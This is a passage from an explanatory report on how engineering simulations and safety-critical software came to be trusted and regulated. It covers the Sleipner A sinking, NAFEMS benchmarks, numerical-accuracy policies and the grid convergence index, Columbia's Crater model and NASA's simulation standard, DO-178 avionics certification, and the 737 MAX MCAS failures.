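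Collins and colleagues tested the effect of these details in a computer model of the tricell. In their first run, the wall failed under 62 meters of water, close to the 65 meters at which the real one failed. Either continuing the stirrups upwards or making the bars half a meter longer would have let the wall hold about another 20 meters. That would have been enough for the 70 meters it had to withstand while the deck was installed, but not for the 105 meters that a proper safety margin required.

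The Norwegian concrete code of 1977 was at fault as well as the software. The engineers had used it to estimate the wall's strength, and it implied that the wall could hold 120 meters of water, almost twice the real figure, so an official norm had made the design less safe. Collins and Vecchio did their analysis for the firm that had designed the reinforcement, which had an interest in sharing the blame, but their prediction was close to the actual failure, which supports their account of the wall's strength.

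Statoil's investigators also found that the engineers had given the joint between the tricell walls the same shear reinforcement as the walls instead of designing it separately. The investigators believed the joint would have been unsafe even if the global analysis had produced correct forces, because it needed its own detailed calculation.

### The calculation by hand

An engineer could have found the shear error with a hand calculation. If water presses evenly along a horizontal strip of tricell wall one meter high, with pressure *w* and distance *L* between the supports, the total load on the strip is *wL*. The two ends are alike, so each carries half the load, *wL*/2.

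NAFEMS uses a simplified wall, and its results correspond to a span of 5 meters. With the 65 meters of water at which the real wall failed, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Seawater weighs about 10 kilonewtons (kN) per cubic meter, so at a depth of 65 meters it presses with about 650 kN on each square meter.
2. The strip has an area of 5 square meters, so the total load is 650 × 5 = 3,250 kN.
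3. Each end carries half of this, or 1,625 kN.

A program that found only 53 percent of the correct shear would have given about 860 kN. An engineer who compared that with the hand calculation would have known at once that something was wrong. The hand figure depends on the simplified shape, but no reasonable change to the span would explain a gap that large.

The end shear follows from the balance of forces and does not depend on the mesh. If the supports pushed back with less than the full load, the wall would accelerate. NAFEMS found that adding up the forces at the nodes of its simplified finite element model gave the correct value, exactly *wL*/2, however coarse the mesh was. The error appeared when engineers instead used the stresses inside the elements, because these need not balance the load.

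Wackers argues that the designers made no error by the standards they had, and disagrees with a Norwegian professor who said that any second-year engineering student with a slide rule would have seen that the results could not be right. The designers' NASTRAN handbook said that results were generally good for elements skewed by up to 45 degrees, and similar elements had passed review on an earlier platform. When the checking firm Veritec raised concerns about long, narrow elements, two consultants went through the model and proposed changes to some of the irregular ones, but the team judged those in the tricells harmless.

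Wackers explains persuasively how the mistake survived so many reviews, but "no error" goes too far. The balance of forces was already known before the platform sank. The company also had reason to be careful with this part of the structure, since tricell corners had cracked while it was building the Statfjord A platform in the 1970s.

The engineers checked some of the most heavily stressed places by hand, but they used the software to find those places. Because the program had understated the shear and the concrete code had overstated the strength, the ends of the tricell walls were not on the list. A hand check could have caught the error only if someone had chosen the location independently of the program. The team also printed graphs of only some results and sent many of the others as computer files directly to the firm that designed the reinforcement.

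### Why the benchmarks did not help

The benchmarks tested programs, but no investigator blamed the sinking on a fault in NASTRAN's code. A program can pass every NAFEMS test and still give a poor answer on a badly drawn mesh. Testing the users would have meant asking the Sleipner team to calculate the shear force in a wall for which the answer was known, with the same elements and the same method of extracting results that they used for the platform.

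Running LE1 might not have been enough to warn the Sleipner team. The team used brick-shaped elements with a node at each of their eight corners, the three-dimensional relatives of the four-node elements in the test, which gave a stress 28 percent too low on a coarse mesh. But LE1 tests the peak stress at the edge of a hole, and an engineer could reasonably have thought that a plain wall under even pressure was easier to analyze. The 1990 collection of benchmarks included a slanted plate, for which slanted elements are a natural choice, but its target was a stress on the underside in the middle of the plate, which would have revealed little about shear at a support. The team had also finished its analysis by the time that edition came out.

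Even a perfectly chosen benchmark would have been optional, because NAFEMS was then a British agency with no authority over engineers in Norway or even in Britain.

Norway had binding rules for offshore structures. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate, which regulated the industry, required an independent consultant to help check the design, but this rule did not ensure that the consultant recalculated the forces. Statoil hired Veritec for the job under a contract that covered only the documents Statoil selected. After the oil price fell in 1985 and 1986, Statoil had also cut the hours its own staff spent on reviews and relied more on the contractor to check its own work. Statoil's investigators concluded that the engineers had built on the global analysis with few independent evaluations of its results.

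### After the sinking

The designers had made the same mistake on the base for Shell's Draugen field, a near miss that came to light only because the Sleipner platform had sunk. Representatives of Norwegian Contractors told Shell about the mistake on the day of the sinking, according to the Norwegian Petroleum Museum's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018). Shell stopped work on the base and ordered its own analyses, some from outside experts. After about three months these agreed with Norwegian Contractors' findings, and work resumed. Sigbjørn Egeland, who managed the construction for Shell, recalled that from then on the company had independent experts test all the important conclusions.

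Statoil needed a new base quickly because it had promised gas to European customers from 1 October 1993. The engineers expected the computer programs to take a long time to correct, so they designed the replacement by hand, with the methods used for the first such platforms twenty years earlier. Most of the base was standing by the time new computer results arrived. The designers used much more steel, the builders tested full-scale sections of the structure, and Statoil delivered the gas on time.

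Other engineers had to wait longer for the details. No regulator led the inquiry, so the companies and their lawyers decided what others could learn. The insurers and some of the field's owners sought compensation, and SINTEF's sixteen technical reports stayed confidential until the parties had settled. Wackers writes that the reports became public in 1997, six years after the accident, and that Statoil had to approve early articles in engineering journals. The reactor piping error had hurt nobody either, but the American regulator had told every plant owner about it within ten days of its shutdown orders.

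SINTEF presented its lessons at a NAFEMS congress that year. *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (Holand, 1997) called for better teaching of basic structural mechanics, closer links between preliminary designs and finite element analysis, and more reliable ways of calculating forces from stresses. It also called for commercial programs to warn users automatically when an error was likely. These recommendations addressed how engineers used the software, which the early benchmarks had not covered.

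The benchmarks are still in use. COMSOL's *Thick Plate*, part of the manual for version 6.4 of its current simulation program, compares the program's results with those of a NAFEMS test of a thick plate. Altair's *OS-V* lists fine-mesh results for the same test from about 7 percent below the target to 10 percent above it, depending on the element. In January 2020, NAFEMS's magazine used eight benchmarks to compare several programs intended for designers, who may have little training in analysis. ESRD's *January 2020 NAFEMS Linear Benchmarks* (2020) describes the comparison and adds the company's own results.

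Reijmers (2024), a Dutch engineer writing for NAFEMS, sees the software's users as the lasting concern. Desktop computers brought finite element analysis into ordinary offices, where novices could run it without the specialists who had controlled access to the old mainframes. In the late 1980s a Dutch working group tried to address this by having beginners practice on benchmarks, so at least some engineers were training on such tests before Sleipner sank.

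NAFEMS later began assessing engineers as well as programs, through a Registered Analyst Scheme that judges whether an individual is competent in finite element analysis. It is unclear whether Sleipner influenced the scheme. Registration is voluntary, and an engineer can buy and run a finite element program without it.

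## Simulation results: when journals, standards bodies and NASA set conditions for trust

In 1986 an American engineering journal announced that it would reject papers on simulated fluid flow that did not address numerical error, the gap between a program's answer and the exact solution of its equations. No accident had prompted the policy. In 2003, engineers working for NASA used a computer model to judge whether a piece of foam had dangerously damaged the space shuttle Columbia. They concluded that the shuttle could land safely, but all seven astronauts died during re-entry. NASA then wrote a standard for simulations of every kind. Specialists had already been publishing advice on simulation for years, so comparing that advice with the standard can show what the accident added.

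### A journal's conditions for publication

Programs that simulate fluid flow divide space into a *grid* of small cells, much as finite element programs divide a structure into a mesh. Halving the width of the cells roughly halves the error in a *first-order* method and cuts it to about a quarter in a *second-order* method. First-order methods also tend to blur sharp changes in the flow.

Patrick Roache, Kirti Ghia and Frank White wrote the 1986 policy on numerical accuracy for ASME's *Journal of Fluids Engineering*, which described weak control of accuracy as a professional problem throughout the field. The longer 1993 version, *Editorial Policy Statement on the Control of Numerical Accuracy*, lists ten criteria. For example, authors must use at least a second-order method and should solve the problem on several grids of clearly different fineness. "Reasonable agreement" with an experiment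 does not excuse a calculation on a single grid, especially if the program has adjustable constants.

The reasons given in 1993 were technical. First-order errors had a "devastating" effect on accuracy, and cheap workstations had become fast enough for authors to make the extra runs. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA) adopted a similar rule for its journals in January 1994. AIAA's *Editorial Policy Statement on Numerical and Experimental Accuracy* gives its purpose as improving the quality of published work.

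Editors could enforce these rules by rejecting papers, but they had no power over engineers who didn't submit any. The 1993 text accepts that many practical engineering calculations would still use first-order methods on a single grid, and objects only to publishing such calculations in the journal.

### The grid convergence index

Authors who ran several grids reported the results in different ways, which made it hard for readers to compare them. In 1993 Roache proposed a uniform measure, the *grid convergence index* (GCI):

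GCI = F|e| / (r^p − 1)

Here *e* is the difference between the results on two grids, as a fraction of the fine-grid result. The ratio of the cell widths is *r*, the order of the method is *p*, and *F* is a safety factor. Suppose that a second-order program calculates the force on an object as 97 on a fine grid and 94 on a grid with cells twice as wide, and that the author uses a safety factor of 3:

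1. The results differ by 3, so *e* is 3/97, or about 3.1 percent.
2. With *r* = 2 and *p* = 2, the bottom of the fraction is 2² − 1 = 3.
3. The index is 3 × 3.1 / 3, or about 3.1 percent, so the author reports 97, give or take about 3.

Dividing by 3 turns the difference between the two grids' results into an estimate of the fine grid's error. In a second-order method, the coarse grid should have four times the error of the fine grid, so the gap between the results should be three times the fine grid's error. Here the gap is 3, which gives an estimated error of 1 and an exact answer of about 98. The safety factor triples the estimated error because two grids are not enough to check that the error is shrinking as the theory predicts.

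A third grid can provide that check. If a grid with cells twice as wide again gave 82, the successive results would differ by 12 and 3, a ratio of four, as expected for a second-order method. In 2008 the Journal of Fluids Engineering recommended three grids and a safety factor of 1.25, which would cut the index in this example to about 1.3 percent. It also promised that reviewers would not challenge the method itself if authors used it, which gave authors a practical reason to adopt it.

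In one of the journal's own examples, a flow separates from a wall as it passes over a step and rejoins the wall farther on. The calculated distance to the point where it rejoins was 5.863, 5.972 and 6.063 times a reference length on grids of 4,500, 8,000 and 18,000 cells. The index for the finest grid was 2.2 percent. Another example shows a weakness in the method, which works best when results approach the answer steadily as the cells shrink. In a simulation of a smoother flow over a step, the calculated speeds swung back and forth between grids at 80 percent of the 22 points examined.

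Like the NAFEMS benchmarks, the index is a tool for verification, so a tiny value does not show that the equations describe the real flow. Engineers need validation against experiments to show that.

### Advice from the professional societies

In 1998 AIAA published a guide to verification and validation for fluid simulations, with common terms and general procedures for judging whether a simulation was credible. AIAA's committee declined to recommend standards because specialists had not yet settled several important issues. In 2006 ASME published V&V 10, a guide for simulations of solid structures. ASME wrote it because managers needed assurance before they based decisions on a model, and because peer review, which had been adequate for hand calculations, could not catch every mistake in a complicated simulation.

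Neither society gave an accident as its reason. Specialists wrote the AIAA guide because they disliked the quality of their field's work. V&V 10 is harder to classify. It came fifteen years after the tool had caused a large loss, the sinking of the Sleipner A platform, so it was not anticipatory, but it was not a reaction to the sinking either.

### The weapons laboratories after the last nuclear test

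The United States carried out its last explosive nuclear test in September 1992, and a moratorium on testing began the following month. Its three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, still had to judge whether aging warheads would work and remain safe. Designers could no longer check a simulation by setting off a bomb, so they needed other grounds for trusting their programs.

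In the mid-1990s the Department of Energy, which owns the laboratories, began a large program to build faster computers and better simulations. Later that decade it added a formal verification and validation program. Researchers compared simulations with records from more than 1,000 past tests, and with new experiments that tested materials and components without a nuclear explosion. Livermore's use of NAFEMS benchmarks from 2003 dates from the same period.

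The end of nuclear testing, rather than a warhead failure, prompted the work. The department could insist on it because it funded it. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the program succeeded, since much of the evidence is secret and the most direct check would be a nuclear test. But some of the methods reached civilian engineers. For instance, the fluids journal's 2008 procedure cites a Sandia report on verification and validation by Oberkampf, Trucano and Hirsch.

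### Columbia's debris model

About 82 seconds after Columbia's launch on 16 January 2003, a block of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day. Over the following weekend, analysts at Boeing, a NASA contractor, estimated the foam's size and speed, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board later found their estimates remarkably accurate. The board's August 2003 report, available from NASA, describes how they used those figures.

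They used a model called Crater, which predicted how deeply debris would penetrate the tiles that protected the shuttle's underside from heat. It was a single equation, adapted from one that engineers had developed in 1966 to estimate damage from tiny meteoroids. NASA normally used it on launch days to judge the danger from small pieces of ice. The board compared the conditions Crater was meant for with those of the Columbia analysis:

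| Quantity | Tested or approved range | Columbia analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of debris | up to 3 cubic inches | 1,200 cubic inches |
| Diameter | 0.4 to 2 inches | 6 inches |
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Density of foam | 1 to 3 pounds per cubic foot | 2.4 |
| Speed | up to 810 feet per second | about 700 |

The foam's speed, density and proportions were within the approved range, but its volume was 400 times that of the largest test piece. The analysts thought it might be 640 times. In Crater's equation, the predicted depth of a hole grows in direct proportion to the width of the debris if its shape, speed and density stay the same. Nobody had tested whether this held for large pieces, because engineers had not believed that such debris could hit the shuttle. The tests had also used single tiles, although tiles on the shuttle sat side by side in large groups.

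The engineer who ran Crater had formal training and a certificate from Boeing but had used the program only twice before. He had reservations about applying it to such a large piece. Boeing had just moved responsibility for the model from California to Houston, and he did not consult the more experienced engineers in California.

Crater predicted that the foam would penetrate deeper than the full thickness of the tile, which could have exposed the aluminum beneath to the heat of re-entry. The team discounted this for two reasons. In tests with small pieces, Crater had predicted more damage than occurred, so engineers considered it conservative. It also did not account for a denser, stronger layer at the bottom of each tile. Both facts were true, but the tests with small pieces gave the team no basis for assuming that Crater would also overestimate the damage from a block 400 times larger.

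The board traced the loss of Columbia to a breach in the front edge of the left wing, according to its summary on Spaceflight Now, so tile damage probably did not destroy the shuttle. Panels of reinforced carbon, not tiles, covered that edge. For these panels the team used a similar equation, which engineers had calibrated in 1984 with small pieces of ice. It indicated that debris would penetrate a panel if it struck at more than 15 degrees. In one of the team's scenarios, the foam hit a panel at 21 degrees, but the team judged that it would not go through because foam is less dense than ice. Some members were uncomfortable with this reasoning. Later in 2003, according to the journalist Warwick, investigators made a hole in a panel from another shuttle by firing foam at it at 777 feet per second.

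Crater's output was alarming, and the false reassurance came from how people interpreted it and from their judgment about the panels. But the board also found the model inadequate for assessing debris damage, a finding that Spaceflight Now reproduces.

### How the doubts were lost

On 24 January the team briefed the mission's engineering manager and stressed how uncertain the analysis was, including the mismatch between the foam and Crater's test pieces. An hour later he summarized the findings for senior managers without the team's charts. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" but reported no threat to the flight. The managers asked no technical questions, and the official minutes left out the foam strike.

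Photographs from orbit might have shown whether the damage was serious. Engineers had wanted them from the second day of the flight, but on the seventh day managers cancelled a request to the military about 90 minutes after it was made. Engineers had to show a "mandatory" need for the pictures, but they could not prove that the damage was serious without them.

The board asked NASA to work out whether anyone could have saved the crew. NASA concluded that workers could have had another shuttle, Atlantis, ready to launch by 10 February, five days before the air in Columbia would have become unsafe. The plan required managers to know of the damage within the first week and everything afterwards to go right. A correct damage analysis could therefore have allowed a rescue attempt, though it might not have brought the crew home.

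NASA had earlier near misses to learn from. Foam had come off the same part of the fuel tank on about a tenth of the flights with usable pictures. In October 2002 a large piece hit one of the rocket boosters. The board found that each safe return made foam strikes seem more acceptable, so engineers treated them as a repair problem. The nuclear regulator had shut down five reactors in 1979 on the same kind of evidence, but NASA took it as reassurance because the shuttle had survived every previous strike.

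### From the accident to NASA-STD-7009

The board recommended better computer models of debris damage for the shuttle, but not a standard for all of NASA's simulations. That idea came from the Diaz Team, a group of executives whom NASA's administrator asked to find lessons for the whole agency. In its January 2004 report, the team called for a standard on how to develop, document and operate models. Work began in May 2005, according to Blattnig, Luckring and colleagues in *NASA Standard for Models and Simulations*. NASA issued an interim version in late 2006 and the permanent one, NASA-STD-7009, in July 2008, more than five years after the accident.

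The accident was one trigger for NASA's standard, but not the only one. Steele (2007), in *The NASA Standard for Models and Simulations*, calls the standard an "indirect result" of the accident. NASA (2010) quotes the agency's chief engineer, who also cited growing reliance on simulation where full tests were "difficult at best". The weapons laboratories had written their rules for much the same reason, though no accident had prompted them.

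The 2008 standard contains 49 requirements. A project first grades each simulation by how bad the consequences of a wrong decision would be and how much the decision depends on the simulation. The standard covers those that score high on both counts. The requirements that respond most directly to Crater are these:

- The project must record the limits within which a model is valid.
- Analysts must stay within those limits or attach a warning that describes how far they may have gone beyond them and what the consequences could be.
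- Reports to decision makers must include an estimate of the uncertainty, or a clear statement that nobody has one.
- Reports must also give the simulation's score on a *credibility scale*.

The original scale grades a simulation from 0 to 4 on eight factors, including verification, validation, the quality of the input data, and the qualifications of the people involved. For validation, a model earns a 2 for matching experiments on simple test problems, a 3 for matching experiments on the problem of interest, and a 4 for matching data from the real system. Crater's tests on single tiles would probably have earned the Columbia analysis no more than a 2. In *Towards a Credibility Assessment of Models and Simulations*, Blattnig, Green and colleagues describe the scale as a measure of how rigorous the work was, so a high score does not guarantee a correct answer.

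The current version, NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), has 43 requirements and splits the scale into two assessments. One covers the model itself, including factors such as verification and validation. The other covers a particular set of results, including whether the model suits the proposed use. Under this version, Crater could have scored respectably as a model for small debris and still failed the assessment for Columbia.

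### New content or new power

Blattnig and colleagues reviewed the existing guidance before NASA wrote its standard, including guides from the AIAA, ASME and the Department of Defense. They found that none contained "actual requirements". The guides mostly covered developing a model, with little on using one and almost nothing on maintaining it. By this account, the deaths led NASA to set requirements and to say more about how models should be used and maintained.

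Much of the NASA standard's content was borrowed, however. NASA took its definitions of verification and validation from the ASME guide with minor changes, and ASME's had evolved from those of AIAA and the Department of Defense. The main danger in the Crater analysis of Columbia was that it used a model under conditions for which nobody had validated it. AIAA's 1998 guide, although it was about fluid flow, had already defined this kind of use as *prediction*. NASA's main addition was to require analysts to tell the people in charge when they were doing this. Blattnig and colleagues, who helped write the standard, acknowledge that many of its requirements are ordinary good engineering practice.

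The best evidence that advice alone had not been enough comes from NASA's own work after the accident. In July 2005, an independent group checking the shuttle program's return to flight reported that NASA had spent tens of millions of dollars on new debris models without using industry and academic methods for verifying and validating them. The modelers had not changed how they worked, even though the AIAA guide was seven years old by then and seven astronauts had died after an analysis that used a model outside the conditions it had been tested for.

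The standard gave NASA a limited way to compel them. Under 33 of the 49 original requirements, a project must document something. For 12 of those, a team may skip the activity if it records the omission. The journal had been stricter in this respect. It refused any paper that failed to estimate its numerical error, while NASA accepts a statement that no estimate exists. NASA allows this because a crew in orbit may need a decision before anyone can finish the analysis.

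The standard does not apply automatically. NASA (2026), a handbook on how to use it, describes it as "highly recommended" for critical decisions but required only when a program, project or office formally says so. Projects may also change the requirements with the approval of a designated technical authority, whose funding is independent of the project. The standard is therefore binding in projects that have adopted it but only advice elsewhere in NASA, much like the guides that came before it.

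It is uncertain whether the standard would have saved Columbia. A written warning about Crater's limits would have been harder to overlook than a spoken remark, but the managers did hear that the analysis was uncertain and asked no further questions. No project had tried the credibility scale when the standard came out, and Blattnig and colleagues recommended that NASA collect data on how projects used it. Such data could show whether analysts comply with the standard, but showing that they make better decisions would take much more evidence.

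According to NASA, V&V 40, which ASME published in 2018 for simulations of medical devices such as heart valves and stents, adapts several concepts from NASA's own standard. V&V 40 calls for more evidence when a decision depends heavily on a model and a mistake could badly hurt a patient. In 2023 the FDA built on it in nonbinding guidance on the credibility of simulations that companies submit with their devices. The agency said it wanted to make its reviews more consistent and increase confidence in such evidence. No patient's death prompted either document, though some of their ideas came from the standard NASA wrote after losing a crew.

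## Avionics and industrial control software: approval before first use

A government regulator must approve the design of a new type of airliner, including its software, before it can carry paying passengers. Knight Capital, by contrast, could start using a new trading program without the SEC's approval. The main standard for aircraft software, DO-178, appeared in January 1982, before anyone had blamed an airline crash on a program. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after their flight software repeatedly pushed their noses down, killing 346 people. Britain's workplace safety regulator also gave early advice on computers that control machines and chemical plants, but the advice was not binding.

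### Guidance for the first digital airliners

Software came into aircraft in the 1970s, according to *Software Specs* (Watrous, 2005). Watrous was president of RTCA, an American non-profit whose committees write technical recommendations for aviation. By the end of the decade, he writes, regulators needed industry-accepted guidance to help them judge whether this software was airworthy. RTCA therefore set up Special Committee 145. A history in *Object-oriented Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*, by the Boeing engineer Elliott (2011), dates the committee to May 1980. A European organization started similar work that year, and the two organizations agreed on common guidance, which RTCA published as DO-178.

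The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves American aircraft, explained its concerns about digital systems while the committee was still working. Treacy (1981), in *FAA Certification Criteria for Critical and Essential Digital Systems*, described these systems as a major challenge because they were much more complex than the analog equipment they replaced, and so harder to evaluate. The paper took its method for developing safe software from SC-145's proposals. Its abstract mentions no accident. The explanation of the original standard that survives in the 1992 edition, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*, also mentions no accident and attributes the standard to a need for guidance on meeting airworthiness requirements.

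Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, found that no crash in passenger service had been attributed to software error, either before DO-178 was issued in 1982 or afterwards. DO-178 is therefore a clearer case of anticipatory regulation than the market access rule.

The first edition was weak, however. It sorted software into three tiers (critical, essential and non-essential) and described good practice, but as Elliott explains, it set no specific objectives. Companies were unsure which documents they had to give regulators. The 1985 edition, DO-178A, was stricter, but many newcomers to the industry did not understand how to satisfy it, and regulators in different regions interpreted it differently. Projects failed because companies and regulators disagreed. These problems led to DO-178B in 1992. Each revision was a response to practical difficulties with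 the previous edition, not to a crash.

### From a failure to a software level

The FAA does not approve software by itself. It approves whole aircraft and engines, because experience has shown that many dangerous situations come from unexpected interactions between systems that engineers thought were separate. Rushby describes the process, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer and the FAA agree on which regulations apply to the new aircraft, and the manufacturer proposes how it will comply.
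2. The manufacturer lists what the aircraft's systems do, such as managing fuel, and works out what would happen if each function failed. A function can stop, work wrongly, or act when it should not. The last two are often more dangerous than the first.
3. It puts each possible failure into one of five categories by its effect on the aircraft and the people in it.
4. It changes the design to make the worst failures rarer or less harmful, for example by adding a backup. No single failure may be enough to cause a catastrophe.
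5. It gives each piece of software a level from A to E, according to the most serious failure the software could cause.
6. The developers carry out the objectives that DO-178B sets for that level and keep the evidence for reviewers.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Acceptable rate per flight hour | Objectives in DO-178B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: the aircraft cannot continue to fly and land safely | 1 in 1 billion | 66 |
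| B | Hazardous: safety margins shrink greatly, or the crew can no longer be relied on | 1 in 10 million | 65 |
| C | Major: a significant but smaller loss of safety | 1 in 100,000 | 57 |
| D | Minor: noticeable, with little effect on safety | no figure | 28 |
| E | No effect | no figure | none |

In Elliott's examples, a failure is major if a fire system releases its gas into the cabin when there is no fire, and minor if a database of navigation aids becomes unavailable and the crew has to change its route.

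DO-178B's objectives specify what developers must do but leave the method to them. They cover planning, reviewing, testing, and tracing each requirement to the code that implements it. People outside the development team must carry out some of them. The law requires manufacturers to get their aircraft approved. DO-178B is the usual way to do this, but the FAA's guidance allows a manufacturer to propose another.

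One Level A objective requires a kind of testing called *modified condition/decision coverage*. Suppose a program should switch on a braking device only if the wheels are on the ground and the engines are idling. The tester must show that each condition can change the result by itself, which takes three tests: one with both conditions true, and one with each of them false in turn. The tester must write these tests from the requirements and then measure which parts of the code they ran. If some code never ran, either the requirements were not detailed enough or the code should not be there. Tests written from Knight Capital's current requirements would not have run Power Peg, the abandoned function that caused the company's trading losses, so this kind of measurement should have drawn attention to it.

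### One catastrophe in a billion hours

American regulations require catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable". FAA guidance explains this as so unlikely that nobody expects them to occur during the whole life of all the aircraft of one type. It suggests a probability of about one in a billion for each hour of flight. Rushby shows how engineers can derive the number:

1. Suppose that a manufacturer builds 100 aircraft of a type, and each flies 3,000 hours a year for 33 years. Together they fly 100 × 3,000 × 33 = 9.9 million hours, or about 10 million.
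2. Suppose that each aircraft has 10 systems, and each system could fail catastrophically in 10 ways. That makes 100 possible catastrophic failures.
3. If the fleet can afford about one catastrophe in 10 million hours, each of the 100 possible failures gets a hundredth of that allowance, or one in a billion hours.

The result is a little less strict than the words it is meant to explain. If a particular failure has a probability of one in a billion per hour, the chance of its happening during the fleet's 10 million hours is about 1 percent, so it can fairly be called unexpected. But if all 100 failures were exactly at the limit, the fleet would suffer one catastrophe on average. Modern fleets are much larger, and 2,000 aircraft each flying the same hours would suffer about 20 on average. European guidance still keeps the figure as a commonly accepted aid to engineering judgment.

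Nobody can test a program for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years. DO-178B's objectives are meant to show that the code does what its requirements specify, and the higher levels require more evidence of this rather than a measured failure rate. Rushby was puzzled that regulators accept more evidence of correctness as a sign of rarer failure, and thought the question had received too little attention.

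His answer, which builds on earlier work by other researchers, begins with the possibility that a program is perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long people use it. Then:

P(software fails) ≤ P(software is imperfect) × P(it fails, if imperfect)

The probability that a program will fail is the probability that it is imperfect multiplied by the probability that an imperfect program will fail. More evidence of correctness lowers the first probability. Aircraft regulators in effect set the second to 1, as though any imperfect program were bound to fail, so the objectives have to make the first extremely small. Nuclear plant regulators instead assume that the software is imperfect and ask for extensive random testing to show that it would fail less than once in every 1,000 times it is needed.

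Rushby doubted that Level A software achieves a rate of one failure in a billion hours. Several recent incidents had involved software with far less than a billion hours of use, so he guessed that the true rate was around one in 10 million hours, or worse. Manufacturers also test complete aircraft heavily, which could plausibly keep an imperfect program's failure rate below one in 1,000. If so, the formula implies a chance of about one in 10,000 that a Level A program is imperfect. The figures are rough, and Rushby admits to skipping steps in the mathematics, but he was more honest than AECL, which gave an unexplained figure for the Therac-25.

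### A good record with several explanations

The safety record up to 2011 was nevertheless very good. Disoriented pilots flying sound aircraft into the ground had accounted for half of all aviation fatalities until a computerized warning system largely ended such accidents.

Rushby offers several explanations besides DO-178B. Investigators examine every accident and incident, and their findings inform later rules. Airliners resemble each other and change slowly, so one standard can fit them all. A small number of companies with long experience write most of the software, and Boeing and Airbus used to supervise their suppliers closely. No airline has flown a large fleet with software written to a lower standard, so nobody can separate these influences. Rushby concludes that the system seems to work rather well, but that nobody knows exactly how well, or why.

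A British study group that visited Boeing and the FAA reported that safety-critical computer systems had been used successfully, but for far too little time to show that any of them was free of dangerous design faults (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998, *The use of computers in safety-critical applications*). The group also concluded that meeting a standard was not enough to prove that a system was fit for its purpose.

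The record also depends on what counts as a software error. Rushby mentions that an airliner's crash on Guam in 1997 was partly due to a wrongly configured database, but this was in a system on the ground. Elliott uses a Lufthansa accident of September 1993 to illustrate Level B, where a failure can kill some of those on board. In essentially every flight software failure that Rushby knew of, the programmers had correctly coded a requirement that was wrong, so investigators who count only coding mistakes as software errors will find almost none.

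### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had a program called the maneuvering characteristics augmentation system, or MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It was supposed to do this when the wings met the air at too steep an angle, which can cause a stall, or loss of lift. According to DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification*, investigators suspect that in both crashes a single faulty sensor wrongly indicated a stall. FAA (2021) lists the reliance on one sensor as the first safety issue in its review of the aircraft, and MCAS's ability to reset itself and push the nose down repeatedly as the second.

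Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea shortly after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing everyone aboard. Nine days later, according to the FAA's *Joint Authorities Technical Review* (2019), the agency issued an emergency directive. It required airlines to add flight manual instructions for what to do if the stabilizer, the horizontal tail surface that MCAS moved, began to move by itself, but it did not change the software. AECL's first remedy at Tyler had also depended on operators, who were to stop using a key on the keyboard. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, again killing everyone aboard, and regulators then grounded the aircraft.

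The FAA asked a panel of experts from its own staff, NASA and foreign aviation authorities to examine how it had approved the aircraft. The panel's October report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that Boeing's documents had not evaluated MCAS "as a complete and integrated function", as quoted by Reuters. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) adds that the FAA could not have assessed Boeing's plans properly because it knew too little about what MCAS did. Insurance Journal (2019) reports that the agency had assigned too few specialists.

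The panel also found signs of "undue pressures" on Boeing employees who approved parts of the design on the FAA's behalf. The FAA has long relied on manufacturers' employees for much of its checking. Rushby acknowledged in 2011 that this could look like a fox guarding a henhouse, but noted the defense that insiders know their systems better than any outsider. The panel's findings weaken that defense, because insiders' knowledge is of little use to a regulator if their employer can pressure them to approve a design.

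The failure was mainly in the safety assessment rather than in the software standard. Neither of the FAA's two issues was a coding error. MCAS was designed to act on one sensor and repeat its commands, and under DO-178B, engineers check code against requirements that have already been settled. A team could have met all 66 objectives for Level A and still produced the same dangerous behavior. The FDA's old manufacturing regulation had a similar limit because it did not cover design.

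The safety assessment should have caught the problem, because under the rule no single failure may cause a catastrophe. MCAS passed with one sensor, so either the assessors thought a false activation would be less than catastrophic, or nobody applied the rule. The panel's finding that Boeing had not evaluated MCAS as a whole makes the first explanation more likely, since people who each see part of a system can easily underestimate what it can do. Rushby had warned years earlier that the weak point was the step from a system's design to the requirements for its software. One of his suggestions was a small independent program that watches for violations of basic safety requirements and signals other systems to ignore the faulty one.

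Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors, to act only once each time they indicate a stall, and never to push the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up. The FAA let the aircraft fly again in November 2020. The next month Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, plainly in response to the crashes. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve each manufacturer's employee who does checks on its behalf, and may not delegate certain critical decisions to a manufacturer until it has reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. In August 2024 the FAA issued a revised rule on safety assessments for the systems of large airliners.

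These reforms changed the assessment and the supervision of manufacturers, but not the software standard. Rapita Systems, a company that sells testing tools, reported in June 2026 that DO-178C, which dates from the winter of 2011–12, was still the current edition and that no major revision was planned. The recent additions to the standard concern processors that run several programs at once, which had nothing to do with the crashes. According to AVweb's *Review Panel*, the panel wanted to improve the approval system, not replace it.

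### Computers in British factories and chemical plants

In 1981, while SC-145 was finishing its draft, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) issued a booklet called *Microprocessors in Industry*. According to *Standards for Computer Control in the Process Sector* (Brazendale, 1995), the booklet explained how the traditional approach to industrial safety would have to change when computers controlled plant and machinery. *Non Self Acting Safety Systems for the Process Industries*, by Black, an oil company engineer, notes that the booklet dealt mainly with machinery and that an association of industrial companies published its own guide to microprocessors that year.

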